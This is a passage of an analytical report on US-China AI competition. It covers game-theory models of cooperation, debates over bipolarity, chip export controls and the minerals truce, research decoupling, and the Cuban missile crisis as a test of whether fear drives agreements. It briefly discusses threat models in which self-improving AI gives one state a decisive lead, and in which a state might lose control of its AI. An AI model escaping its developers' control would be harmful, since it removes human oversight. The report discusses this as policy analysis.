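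More fear of a collision makes both sides more careful in Chicken. In the equilibrium where each side chooses at random, if the payoff from a collision, P, is −1, each presses ahead two-thirds of the time and they collide in four rounds out of nine. If P is −10, they collide in only one round in 36. But each collision is much worse, and a state that wants to exploit its rival's caution has more opportunity to do so.

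The basic model also assumes that each side sees cheating immediately, cares only about its own payoff and can win only a modest prize. The table shows how changing each assumption separately affects the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

| Change to the game | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Fear of disaster lowers P to 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Each side minds falling behind (k = 0.5 in Grieco's formula) | 0.69 |
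| Cheating stays hidden for four rounds | 0.84 |
| A winner-take-all prize raises T to 50 | 0.96 |

Judging by these invented numbers, better detection could do more for cooperation than a scare. If the two governments could shorten the delay in the fourth row from four rounds to one, the threshold would fall from 0.84 to 0.50. That is difficult with a technology that is hard to count, although Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might help to monitor agreements.

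The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker with equal stakes. A president who leaves office in two years may care less about the distant future than the country does, and companies that profit from a race may lobby for one. When power is unequal, the country in the lead may see mutual restraint as giving up its advantage, while the one behind may see the same agreement as a way to keep it behind permanently.

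### Two poles can still sign treaties

Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), gave the classic argument that two-power systems are stable. Each power has one main rival to watch, neither depends heavily on allies who might desert it, and each can answer a threat by building up its own strength. Waltz used "stable" mainly to mean that the system lasts and its leading powers avoid war with each other. His argument undermines the assumption that a world with two poles must drift towards conflict, as Bipolar World does, though he did not claim that the two powers would cooperate.

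The Cold War shows that a bipolar order doesn't rule out cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union led hostile alliances and traded very little, yet they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, the first limits on strategic arms in 1972 and a treaty abolishing a class of missiles in 1987. The United States also shared information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accident on the Soviet side would have endangered Americans too.

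Bipolar World conflates how power is distributed with what the powerful do with it. American and Chinese firms could stop sharing chips, models and data while their governments kept a treaty on autonomous weapons. A world with five technology blocs could also have no such treaty.

The Cold War comparison has limits. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and governments owned the weapons they negotiated over, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. Waltz also thought that low interdependence helped the superpowers avoid conflict, and the United States and China began their rivalry with far closer economic ties. A weaker version of the scenario's claim, that bipolar rivalry makes cooperation rarer and narrower, fits both the theory and the Cold War reasonably well.

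### Is the world bipolar at all?

Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University in Beijing dated the start of a bipolar world to 2019, in a Chinese article that Jennifer Lind cites in her work on polarity. In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019), Yan calculates a state's power by adding up its military, economic and cultural capability and multiplying the sum by its political leadership, so bad leadership can cancel out a strong army and economy. Leadership does affect a state's power, but nobody can measure it as objectively as military spending.

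Yan, a leading proponent of the bipolar view, thought US-Chinese rivalry would centre on digital technology more than on ideology. In *The Age of Uneasy Peace* (2019), he also expected other countries to side with Washington on some issues and Beijing on others, without forming rigid blocs or facing the forced choice that defines Bipolar World.

Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, judges how powerful a country must be to count as a great power by comparing today's states with the great powers of the past. Her thresholds come from data for 1820 to 1990, according to India's World's *The global order is now bipolar, dominated by the U.S. and China*. Past great powers, such as the Soviet Union, often competed dangerously with the leading state despite being much poorer. By Lind's standard, China is a superpower on most dimensions, while Russia and India are not even great powers. She expects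 bipolarity to last for some time and thinks India's rise is the most likely thing to end it.

*Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023) defines polarity as the distribution of the resources that states can use to pursue their aims, and concludes that the world is still closer to unipolarity than to anything else. The United States has the strongest military, the biggest economy, a vast share of the leading technology firms and the dominant alliance system. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that China has made the seas near its coast dangerous for American forces. In a reply on the website of CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, Joshua Shifrinson argues that their own indicators are evidence against unipolarity.

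Whether the world looks bipolar depends largely on how power is measured. In *It Is a Bipolar World Whether Folks Like It or Not*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner reviewed seven measures that Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper had collected in support of a multipolar view. GDP per capita did suggest several poles. Michael Beckley's measure, which multiplies total output by output per person and so favours rich countries, suggested only one. An index called CINC put China well ahead of the United States, but it counts things like population and steel production, which favour large industrial countries.

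Brooks and Wohlforth mainly measure the gap between first and second place, while Lind asks whether the country in second place is strong enough to be a dangerous rival, so they could agree on every figure and still reach different conclusions. Lind's question is more relevant to the security dilemma, which requires a serious competitor but not an equal one. It is less useful for understanding the other half of a bipolar technology order, in which third countries have to choose a side. According to Ashford and Cooper, non-aligned countries accounted for about 1 percent of world military spending as late as the 1960s and now account for 15 percent. These countries may therefore find it easier to refuse.

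Segal calls the world "currently bipolar" in AI. The United States produced 40 notable models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three. But China had only about 15 percent of global GPU cluster performance in May 2025, a fifth of the American share, and on that measure AI looked closer to unipolar. Segal reports that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to lead in some part of the technology stack, though he doubts they can catch up if AI remains so expensive and begins to improve itself.

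### Would a decisive lead remove the reward for restraint?

Some analysts think AI differs from earlier military technologies because the first country to reach a certain level would win permanently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research, and the leader's advantage starts to grow on its own. The leader then uses its systems to develop new weapons, perhaps including missile defences that work against a nuclear attack. With these, it can disarm everyone else with few losses of its own and stop all rival AI programmes.

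If one side could win the race decisively, cooperation in the repeated game would break down, because it depends on each side being able to reward or punish the other in later rounds. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 that saw a 50 percent chance of the race ending in each round would behave as if the factor were 0.45, which is below the threshold for cooperation. The prize for winning would also be enormous. This is the strongest argument for the scenario's claim that competition ends all cooperation, and it requires only that governments believe a decisive lead is possible.

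There are good reasons to doubt that such a lead would last. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent attacker. Others think espionage would soon erase the advantage, or that new inventions would take years to get through procurement and production. Rendall and colleagues still worry that a state might act too quickly in a crisis if it wrongly feared a first strike.

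The main objection Rendall and colleagues raise to their own argument is that the winner might lose control of its AI. If that risk is large enough, the payoff from pressing ahead alone (T) falls below the payoff from mutual restraint (R). The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt, in which each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Neither government would want its rival to lose control, so each would have a reason to share safety research, just as the United States shared information about nuclear safeguards. This argument affects policy only if leaders take the danger seriously, and Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern about it.

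Another reply is that the race is partly invented. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the account of China racing towards superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. Washington has not raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. Critics cited by He and Heeks compare the AI race with the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on inflated estimates of Soviet strength.

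This criticism is persuasive about superintelligence, where there is little public evidence that China is racing, but less so about military AI in general. The literature that He and Heeks review also describes the Chinese army's shift towards what it calls "intelligentized warfare", and China could be pursuing more advanced AI in secret. Exposing the story as exaggerated would not necessarily end it either, because Beijing may decide to race if it hears often enough that Washington already is.

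A third group thinks AI is powerful but fairly ordinary. It expects AI to take over much human work without giving any country the means to defeat all the others, a view Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that even very capable systems will take decades to change the economy, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. By contrast, Rendall and colleagues describe the growing role of AI coding agents in AI engineering as arguably an early stage of self-reinforcing progress.

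Slow adoption would give the United States and China many more opportunities to reward each other's restraint. They would still compete over chips, markets and military uses, and worry about who gained more, but neither would have to treat each agreement as its last chance to stay ahead.

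## How far has the world split into two technology blocs?

By late 2026 the United States and China had separated furthest in advanced chips, though some chips still got past the barriers and the two governments bargained over those barriers. They had separated less in other areas. China still supplied minerals that American factories needed, and many third countries used technology from both. Bipolar World anticipated much of American policy, but not that the two governments would keep striking deals or that Beijing would itself reject American chips.

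### Chips

American controls on AI chips began on October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, limited the advanced chips China could buy and its means of making them. BIS strengthened both limits in October 2023. In December 2024, its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) widened American control over goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

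The next step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted buyers into tiers by country. In May 2025, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could supply approved Chinese customers with the H200, a processor for training and running advanced models. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the volume that went to American customers, independent US laboratories had to test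 the chips, and a 25 percent tariff applied to chips that entered the United States on their way to China. Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

After that, Beijing was the main obstacle. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, arrived only in August 2026, under import licences that China granted one at a time. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter to October 25, then stopped shipping. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in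 Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

The Chinese government was rationing these chips, and prices suggest that Chinese companies' demand for them was strong despite the low sales. In *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*, Sen cites a report that a server with eight H200s sold in China for about $900,000 in late October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also placed orders worth over $35 billion for more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow.

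James describes Chinese-made chips as having cornered the home market. That is hard to reconcile with tripled prices unless Chinese factories cannot make enough chips, and Sen notes that American limits on memory chips and manufacturing equipment restrict their output. Shay Boloor, an investment strategist Sen quotes, thinks the limits may speed up the development of Chinese substitutes by giving local suppliers captive customers. Beijing's import policy makes sense on that view, since it trades computing power for Chinese AI developers now for a domestic chip industry later. Burrows and Mueller-Kaler had heard that some people in Beijing saw decoupling as useful, and by 2026 a similar view had apparently become policy.

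Washington also tried to stop Chinese companies from renting time abroad on advanced chips they could not buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank among the top importers of American AI chips as data centres there sold computing power into China. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not make clear whether renting counted. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the restriction applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they were. A Malaysian company with Chinese customers is not such a subsidiary.

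BIS (2026) announced an interim rule on renting chips on November 15, 2026, which took effect four days later. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American government's measure of computing power. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The stock in Hong Kong was 800 times as large, so the threshold is probably low enough to catch most serious AI development. Sites that work as one pool count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing the chips among several buildings. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content, such as those on shopping sites and social media.

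BIS also maintains that the 2023 rule has always covered chips for a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS advises firms that broke the rule by reading it more narrowly to report themselves. Earlier in November, Nvidia had reportedly asked its data-centre partners to earn at least 51 percent of their cloud revenue from customers outside China, perhaps with such a test in mind.

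The two sets of restrictions now reinforce each other, although neither government seems to have planned this. Beijing keeps most of the licensed chips out of the mainland, and Washington limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent elsewhere.

### Minerals and the truce

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's latest chip controls. These materials are used in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36 percent of the world's mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

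China then imposed controls on rare earths, a different group of metals, in April 2025. That October it widened them sharply and added lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds (The News International, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). China's export controls helped force Washington to back down in that year's trade war. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea, and each side suspended some of its measures for a year.

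Neither side let the truce lapse when its one-year term ended. The table shows the situation at the end of November 2026. The Affiliates Rule, in the third row, would extend American export restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

| Measure | Government | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States (2024) | China | On hold until January 27, 2027 |
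| Wider rare-earth controls (October 2025) | China | On hold until January 10, 2027 |
| Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | United States | On hold until January 10, 2027 |
| Case-by-case licences for the H200 (January 2026) | United States | Open, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Limits on renting chips abroad (November 2026) | United States | In force |

The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) points out that the new date for the Affiliates Rule matches the truce, and that the rule's future may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy.

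The November chip rule was a harder test. It came out days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said it violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. Yet on November 24 the ministry extended its pause on the minerals ban by two months. The day before, Trump had helped restore Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict chip controls, as head of Nvidia. The month's events therefore gave evidence of both a closing bloc and a thaw.

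The truce is a working agreement, which contradicts the scenario's claim that competition leaves no room for any cooperation. But it is fragile, because it lasts only while each government can hurt the other, and both are trying to become less vulnerable, China by making its own chips and the United States by finding other sources of rare earths.

### Computing power and models

Segal's figure for the American lead in computing power is for May 2025, before the licensed H200 sales. Such counts usually assign a cluster to the country where it is located, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia adds to Malaysia's share. The gap between the computing power available to American and Chinese developers was therefore probably narrower than five to one, and the November rule should widen it again if BIS can enforce it.

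The gap between the finished models has been much smaller than the gap in computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Laboratories that follow can learn from published papers and released models, and can skip the leader's failed experiments. But this lag doesn't measure how many customers each side can serve, which is where a chip shortage would probably hurt Chinese companies first.

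Models also cross borders far more easily than chips. Several Chinese companies release theirs with open weights, so anyone can download the trained models and run them on their own machines. Washington has no central point from which it could cut off a copy already running in Nairobi or São Paulo. The AI Diffusion Rule had introduced a US export control on model weights, but the November rule removed it.

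### Research and students

The best evidence on research comes from Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*. They collected nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and 1.2 million papers outside AI that cited them up to 2023. For each year, they built one network of countries whose researchers wrote papers together and another of countries whose papers cited each other.

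Raw counts would mislead, because large countries write many papers with everyone. In 2021 Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France and Tunisia only 52, but France accounted for nearly 15 percent of Tunisia's international collaborations and about 5 percent of Italy's. Gallo and colleagues therefore compared each link with what chance would produce. They modelled random networks in which every country kept, on average, its total volume of links and its number of partners, and calculated

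z = (observed volume − expected volume) / standard deviation.

They treated a relationship as significant when its z-score was above 2. A negative score means two countries work together less than chance would predict.

On this measure, the United States and China moved apart in both joint papers and citations between 2000 and 2021, even though the number of papers they wrote together rose. Some invented figures show how both can be true. If chance predicts 1,000 joint papers with a standard deviation of 50 and two countries write 900, z is −2. If they later write 1,800, but have grown so much that chance predicts 2,200 with a standard deviation of 80, z falls to −5 while their collaboration has doubled. So Gallo and colleagues found that collaboration grew, but by less than chance would predict. Bipolar World describes a harsher split, in which new firewalls hamper existing flows.

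The divergence also began long before the chip controls of 2022 and before the China Initiative, the American programme that investigated Chinese researchers from 2018 to 2022, so neither policy can have started it. China's rapid growth gave its researchers more partners to choose from, which may explain some of the early divergence. The data end too early to show the effects of the chip controls.

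Other countries did not split neatly into two blocs. Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant research ties with 46 countries on several continents, while China had them with 17, mostly neighbours or long-standing partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The longer trend favoured China. Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China, but a large group that includes Brazil and Russia moved closer to China alone. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both.

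Some of these classifications are inconsistent. In one part of the analysis, Australia and Spain appear among the countries that drew closer to both powers, and in another they appear among those converging only on China. Research ties are also a poor guide to political loyalty. South Korea and Taiwan moved towards China and away from the United States in research co-authorship, though both rely on American military support.

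The number of Chinese students in the United States fell 29 percent, from about 373,000 in the 2019/20 academic year to about 266,000 in 2024/25, according to the Institute of International Education's *Open Doors* survey. The pandemic caused part of the drop. American policy has been inconsistent. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields, but in August Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then enrolled. In the scenario, Western universities push Chinese students out. That had not happened by 2025, though prospective students had good reason to worry about further policy changes.

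### Do other countries have to choose?

Buyers of American chips face the strongest pressure to choose a side. BIS warned in May 2025 that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, "risks violating" American export rules. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre that already serves Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chips. If it does not share enough information about its customers, exporters must presume the worst. BIS also raised the possibility of import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

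The 2026 rule comes close to the secondary sanctions in Bipolar World, but it attaches conditions to an American product, whereas Burrows and Mueller-Kaler imagined Washington punishing technology companies in Europe, Asia and the Middle East for keeping any Chinese partners. A Malaysian operator must decide whether to sell large amounts of computing power to ByteDance, but its government can still trade with China, and other Malaysian companies can build their businesses on Chinese models.

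Southeast Asia profited from its position between the two powers, although the scenario expected it to lean towards Beijing. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, but American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Their easiest way to keep growing may be to host American cloud companies. Malaysia's trade minister has already said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

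Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates among the destinations that require a licence, unless every company involved has prior approval. The Vanguard USA's summary of the rule leaves the Emirates out. If Holland & Knight are right, Washington can decide which companies get chips in a country that Burrows and Mueller-Kaler expected to push back. The Emirates were already under American pressure in December 2021, when they suspended talks on buying F-35 fighter jets, partly because the United States objected to Huawei equipment in their networks.

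India has not joined either bloc. Relative to chance, its research ties weakened sharply with the United States and strengthened with China, but its researchers still worked with Americans more often than chance would predict. Gallo and colleagues suggest that India may be becoming a pole of its own. This fits Burrows and Mueller-Kaler's report that the Indian experts they spoke to disliked binary choices.

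Both powers also try to attract partners. An American executive order of July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, directed the Commerce Department to support packages that combine chips, data centres, models and applications. A country that buys one gets a working system but is exposed to changes in American policy. Within two years Washington published a worldwide licensing system, declined to enforce it and replaced it with another. China's counterpart is the Digital Silk Road, the part of its Belt and Road programme that covers networks, data centres and other digital infrastructure. China's open-weight models now also spread its technology abroad, without a treaty or a loan. A ministry that downloads a free model can replace it the next year, so using one is weak evidence of the loyalty described in the 2021 story, in which most Belt and Road countries "remain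 loyal to Beijing".

### Ways around the choice

Managed interdependence would mean Washington and Beijing deliberately keeping some ties and agreeing limits on how they use them against each other. The truce is a crude version of this, weakened by its short terms. The main suspensions expire within three weeks of each other in January 2027, and two-month extensions give companies little reason to rely on it. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) argues that firms that have paid to find other suppliers may keep them even after tensions ease. If both sides keep renewing the truce at the last minute, official decoupling could therefore slow while companies continue to decouple.

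*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recommends that countries outside the rivalry form small partnerships built on complementary strengths. Liu thinks AI independence is out of reach for middle powers, states with real technological weight that can't match the United States or China alone. One might contribute chip equipment, another electricity and a third research talent. This is more realistic than asking each of them to build everything, but a coalition that uses American chips would still be subject to American law. It could negotiate the terms but couldn't exempt itself from them. The November rule applies to foreign-made products that contain controlled American chips, even when the chips are a small part of the product. It also disadvantages chip designers from outside a list of favoured countries, which omits Israel, a close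 American partner.

A third stack would go further and give Europe, perhaps with others, its own chips, computing power and models. In 2020 German entrepreneurs complained to Burrows and Mueller-Kaler about a lack of EU funding and unity. Six years later the EU has a €30 billion plan for "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres, but most of it is still unfunded (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Even with the money, data centres full of Nvidia chips would give Europe control over its computing power but leave it dependent on Nvidia for the chips.

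European research is also less united than its size suggests. Gallo and colleagues found that the most productive EU countries and Britain work closely with smaller neighbours but not with one another, and that the gaps between the leading countries are growing. Germany has moved closer to the United States, while France has moved closer to both the United States and China. Europe can therefore help connect the two powers, but it is doubtful that it could form a third bloc, and a third technology stack looks unlikely before the early 2030s.

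### What decoupling costs

In the Bipolar World scenario, innovation slows everywhere. Two well-known economic models support the idea that a technological split would be expensive. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, Cerdeiro and colleagues (2021) estimated losses of around 5 percent of GDP for many economies. The losses come from lost trade in high-technology goods, workers and capital moving into less productive uses, and slower spread of foreign knowledge.

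*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, a 2022 study by Góes and Bekkers at the World Trade Organization, divides the world into an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc according to how governments vote at the United Nations. In its most severe scenario, trade between the blocs nearly stops and some regions lose as much as 12 percent of their welfare. Poor regions lose the most because their companies learn from the advanced goods they import.

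Both estimates assume a much more complete split than the one that exists. In 2026 the main barriers covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them, Chinese companies could still get some of those chips, and knowledge spread across borders through open-weight models without any trade in goods. Assigning every country to a bloc also assumes that all of them must choose a side, which most have so far avoided. The figures are better read as estimates of the losses from a complete Bipolar World than of damage already done.

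Evidence on actual costs is more modest, and most of it concerns tariffs. Mint cites a McKinsey estimate that American imports from China fell by about $130 billion in 2025 and that other suppliers replaced roughly two-thirds of the loss. Laptops from Southeast Asia cost on average 20 percent more than those from China. Mint also cites a study of the 2018–19 trade conflict, which found that firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier outside China. This evidence shows costs for companies and their customers, but it doesn't show that anyone invents less. AI has advanced very quickly since 2022, which counts against the simple claim that the split slows innovation. AI might have advanced faster still with open trade, although rivalry has also encouraged both governments to spend more on it.

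### The scenario against the record

After 2021 the contest moved from 5G to the chips used to train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. The scenario leaves these chips out. The shift changed who had leverage, because countries could buy 5G equipment from several suppliers but had no close substitute for Nvidia and its manufacturer in Taiwan.

The scenario also assumes that each government follows a consistent policy. It doesn't account for an American administration that licenses chips for Chinese buyers in January and restricts their access to rented chips in November, or for a Chinese government that leaves the licensed chips in a warehouse. It casts Washington as the only one making threats and everyone else as a target, so it leaves out China's hold over critical minerals, which restrained American policy more than any third country's objections did.

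| Claim in Bipolar World | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competition edges out all cooperation | Not borne out | Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and both governments kept extending their truce |
| Countries in Europe and Asia have to choose | Partly borne out | True for data centres that want American chips, much less so for models, research and trade |
| Adopters of Chinese 5G pay a price | Partly borne out | Huawei complicated an American arms sale to the Emirates, but the main pressure moved to chips |
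| Secondary sanctions on firms with Chinese partners | Partly borne out | Data centres with large Chinese customers risk losing American chips, but no general ban exists |
| The Biden administration continues decoupling | Borne out | It introduced or tightened chip controls in 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Southeast Asia leans towards Beijing | Partly borne out | The region served Chinese customers, but with American chips |
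| Western universities push Chinese students out | Partly borne out | Numbers in the United States fell by 29 percent in five years, and about 266,000 remained |
| New American firewalls block knowledge | Partly borne out | The barriers surround computing power, while papers and open-weight models still cross |
| AI development turns military | Partly borne out | Military fears drive the controls, but the main Chinese buyers are internet companies |
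| Multilateral institutions weaken | Partly borne out | Washington and Beijing settled their chip and mineral disputes between themselves |
| Innovation slows across the world | Not borne out | AI advanced quickly, and the large loss estimates assume a far deeper split |

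## Do near-catastrophes make rival powers cooperate?

The United States and China have not been through a crisis as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis, so we can't tell from events since 2021 whether Multilateral Resurgence is realistic. The evidence has to come from other rivals and from smaller US-Chinese crises, and it supports a more limited claim than the one in the scenario. Frightened governments have several times agreed on ways to avoid a repeat, such as hotlines and rules for warships, but they usually kept competing, and many crises made the next one more dangerous.

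### The claim, step by step

The crisis in the Multilateral Resurgence scenario can lead to an agreement only if shared fear changes what both governments believe about their rivalry and makes restraint easier to defend at home. Governments that sign an agreement after a crisis might have done so without it, so each of these steps needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
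|---|---|---|
| Shared fear | Letters, diaries and minutes from both capitals show alarm at the time | Only one side was alarmed, or leaders first spoke of fear years later |
| Changed beliefs | The same leaders give up a position they held before, at some cost | A new leader or a shift in military power explains the change |
| Lower domestic cost | Generals, legislators or voters accept terms they had opposed | Leaders have to hide their concessions |
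| Agreement | One side accepts terms it had recently refused | Talks were already heading for the same terms |

A near-catastrophe is a crisis that both powers survive and both recognise could have ended in disaster. That shared recognition is the first step towards cooperation, and the definition already assumes it. A fair test therefore has to start with all dangerous crises, including those that one side dismissed, and count how often both governments came away frightened.

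### Cuba, 1962

On October 14, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on October 22. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba and his secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

There is strong evidence that both leaders feared war during the Cuban missile crisis. On October 26, 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the two sides should not pull on the ends of a rope in which the knot of war was tied. The next day a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's approval, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. American ships also dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one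 in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen.

Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) says the Cuban missile crisis chastened leaders on both sides and made them want better ways to handle the next crisis. Communication was an obvious place to start, because Khrushchev's letter of October 26 had taken about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement on June 20, 1963, and the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* calls it "no coincidence" that this came only months after the crisis. The first hotline was a teletype link for written messages, although it is popularly remembered as a telephone.

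Ten days earlier, Kennedy had promised in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. In the Arms Control Association's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the political scientist Graham Allison argues that the main lesson Kennedy took from the crisis was that the powers had to accept mutual constraints, and that to get them he would have to begin by constraining the United States.

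The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on August 5, 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. U.S. Mission Geneva's *Milestones in U.S.-Russian Arms Control* (2012) calls it a precursor to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements, in May 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences.

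The crisis reduced the domestic political risk of restraint less than this sequence suggests. Kennedy's approval rating rose above 70 percent after the crisis, and the Senate approved the test ban by 80 votes to 19. But to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after signing the treaty. He also kept the agreement to remove US missiles from Turkey secret, because he expected Americans and their allies to see an open missile trade as weakness.

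### What had begun before the crisis

Neither the hotline nor the test ban was a new idea in October 1962. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* traces the hotline to discussions that started in 1954, when Moscow proposed safeguards against surprise attack. In July 1962, three months before the crisis, the Soviet Union suggested better communications between heads of government. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Moscow would not separate this from the rest of its disarmament programme, which had little chance of success. On December 12, 1962, the United States proposed measures to reduce the risk of war that the two sides could adopt without a wider disarmament agreement. The crisis seems to have made both governments willing to agree on a small, useful measure separately from the larger programme. That is a real effect, but a smaller one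 than producing the idea or convincing two hostile governments of its value from scratch.

The test ban has a longer history. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts more than eight years of negotiations before the signing. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* counts more than 17 years because it starts with a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union called for a ban from the mid-1950s and unilaterally stopped testing in March 1958, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests.

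Talks followed, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted no full-scale nuclear test for nearly three years. Unlike the 1963 treaty, this pause also covered underground tests. The three governments stopped testing without a near-catastrophe to prompt them, and a smaller crisis later helped to derail the talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the talks were already struggling over verification when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 over its territory in May 1960, and they then collapsed for the rest of Dwight Eisenhower's presidency. They resumed in spring 1961, but the Soviet Union began testing again that September, when tension over Berlin was high.

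In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered Moscow a choice between a complete nuclear test ban with inspections and a partial ban without them. Moscow refused both. Less than a year later it accepted the partial ban on similar terms, and this reversal is the best evidence that the crisis mattered. The two sides still disagreed about inspections after the crisis. Khrushchev offered two or three a year and Kennedy wanted at least seven, so they left out underground tests, the only kind that was hard to detect from abroad. The test ban fits the result of the repeated game described earlier, in which quick detection increased cooperation more than fear did.

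Khrushchev may also have had other reasons to cooperate. *Back from the Brink* (Weil 2011), an undergraduate thesis, compares the idea that he learned from the crisis with explanations based on the nuclear balance, the quarrel with China and Soviet domestic politics. The quarrel with China is a serious candidate, because Soviet and Chinese party officials met in Moscow in July 1963 to repair their alliance and failed in the same weeks that the test-ban talks succeeded. Many people also feared fallout. Scientists had found radioactive deposits in American wheat and milk in 1959, and a ban on atmospheric tests would have been popular even without the missile crisis.

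Without the Cuban missile crisis, the hotline probably would not have been set up as early as 1963. The crisis probably also brought the test ban forward, perhaps by several years. Its connection to SALT is much weaker, because by 1972 Kennedy and Khrushchev had been out of office for years and the military balance had changed.

### Fear can also lead to arming

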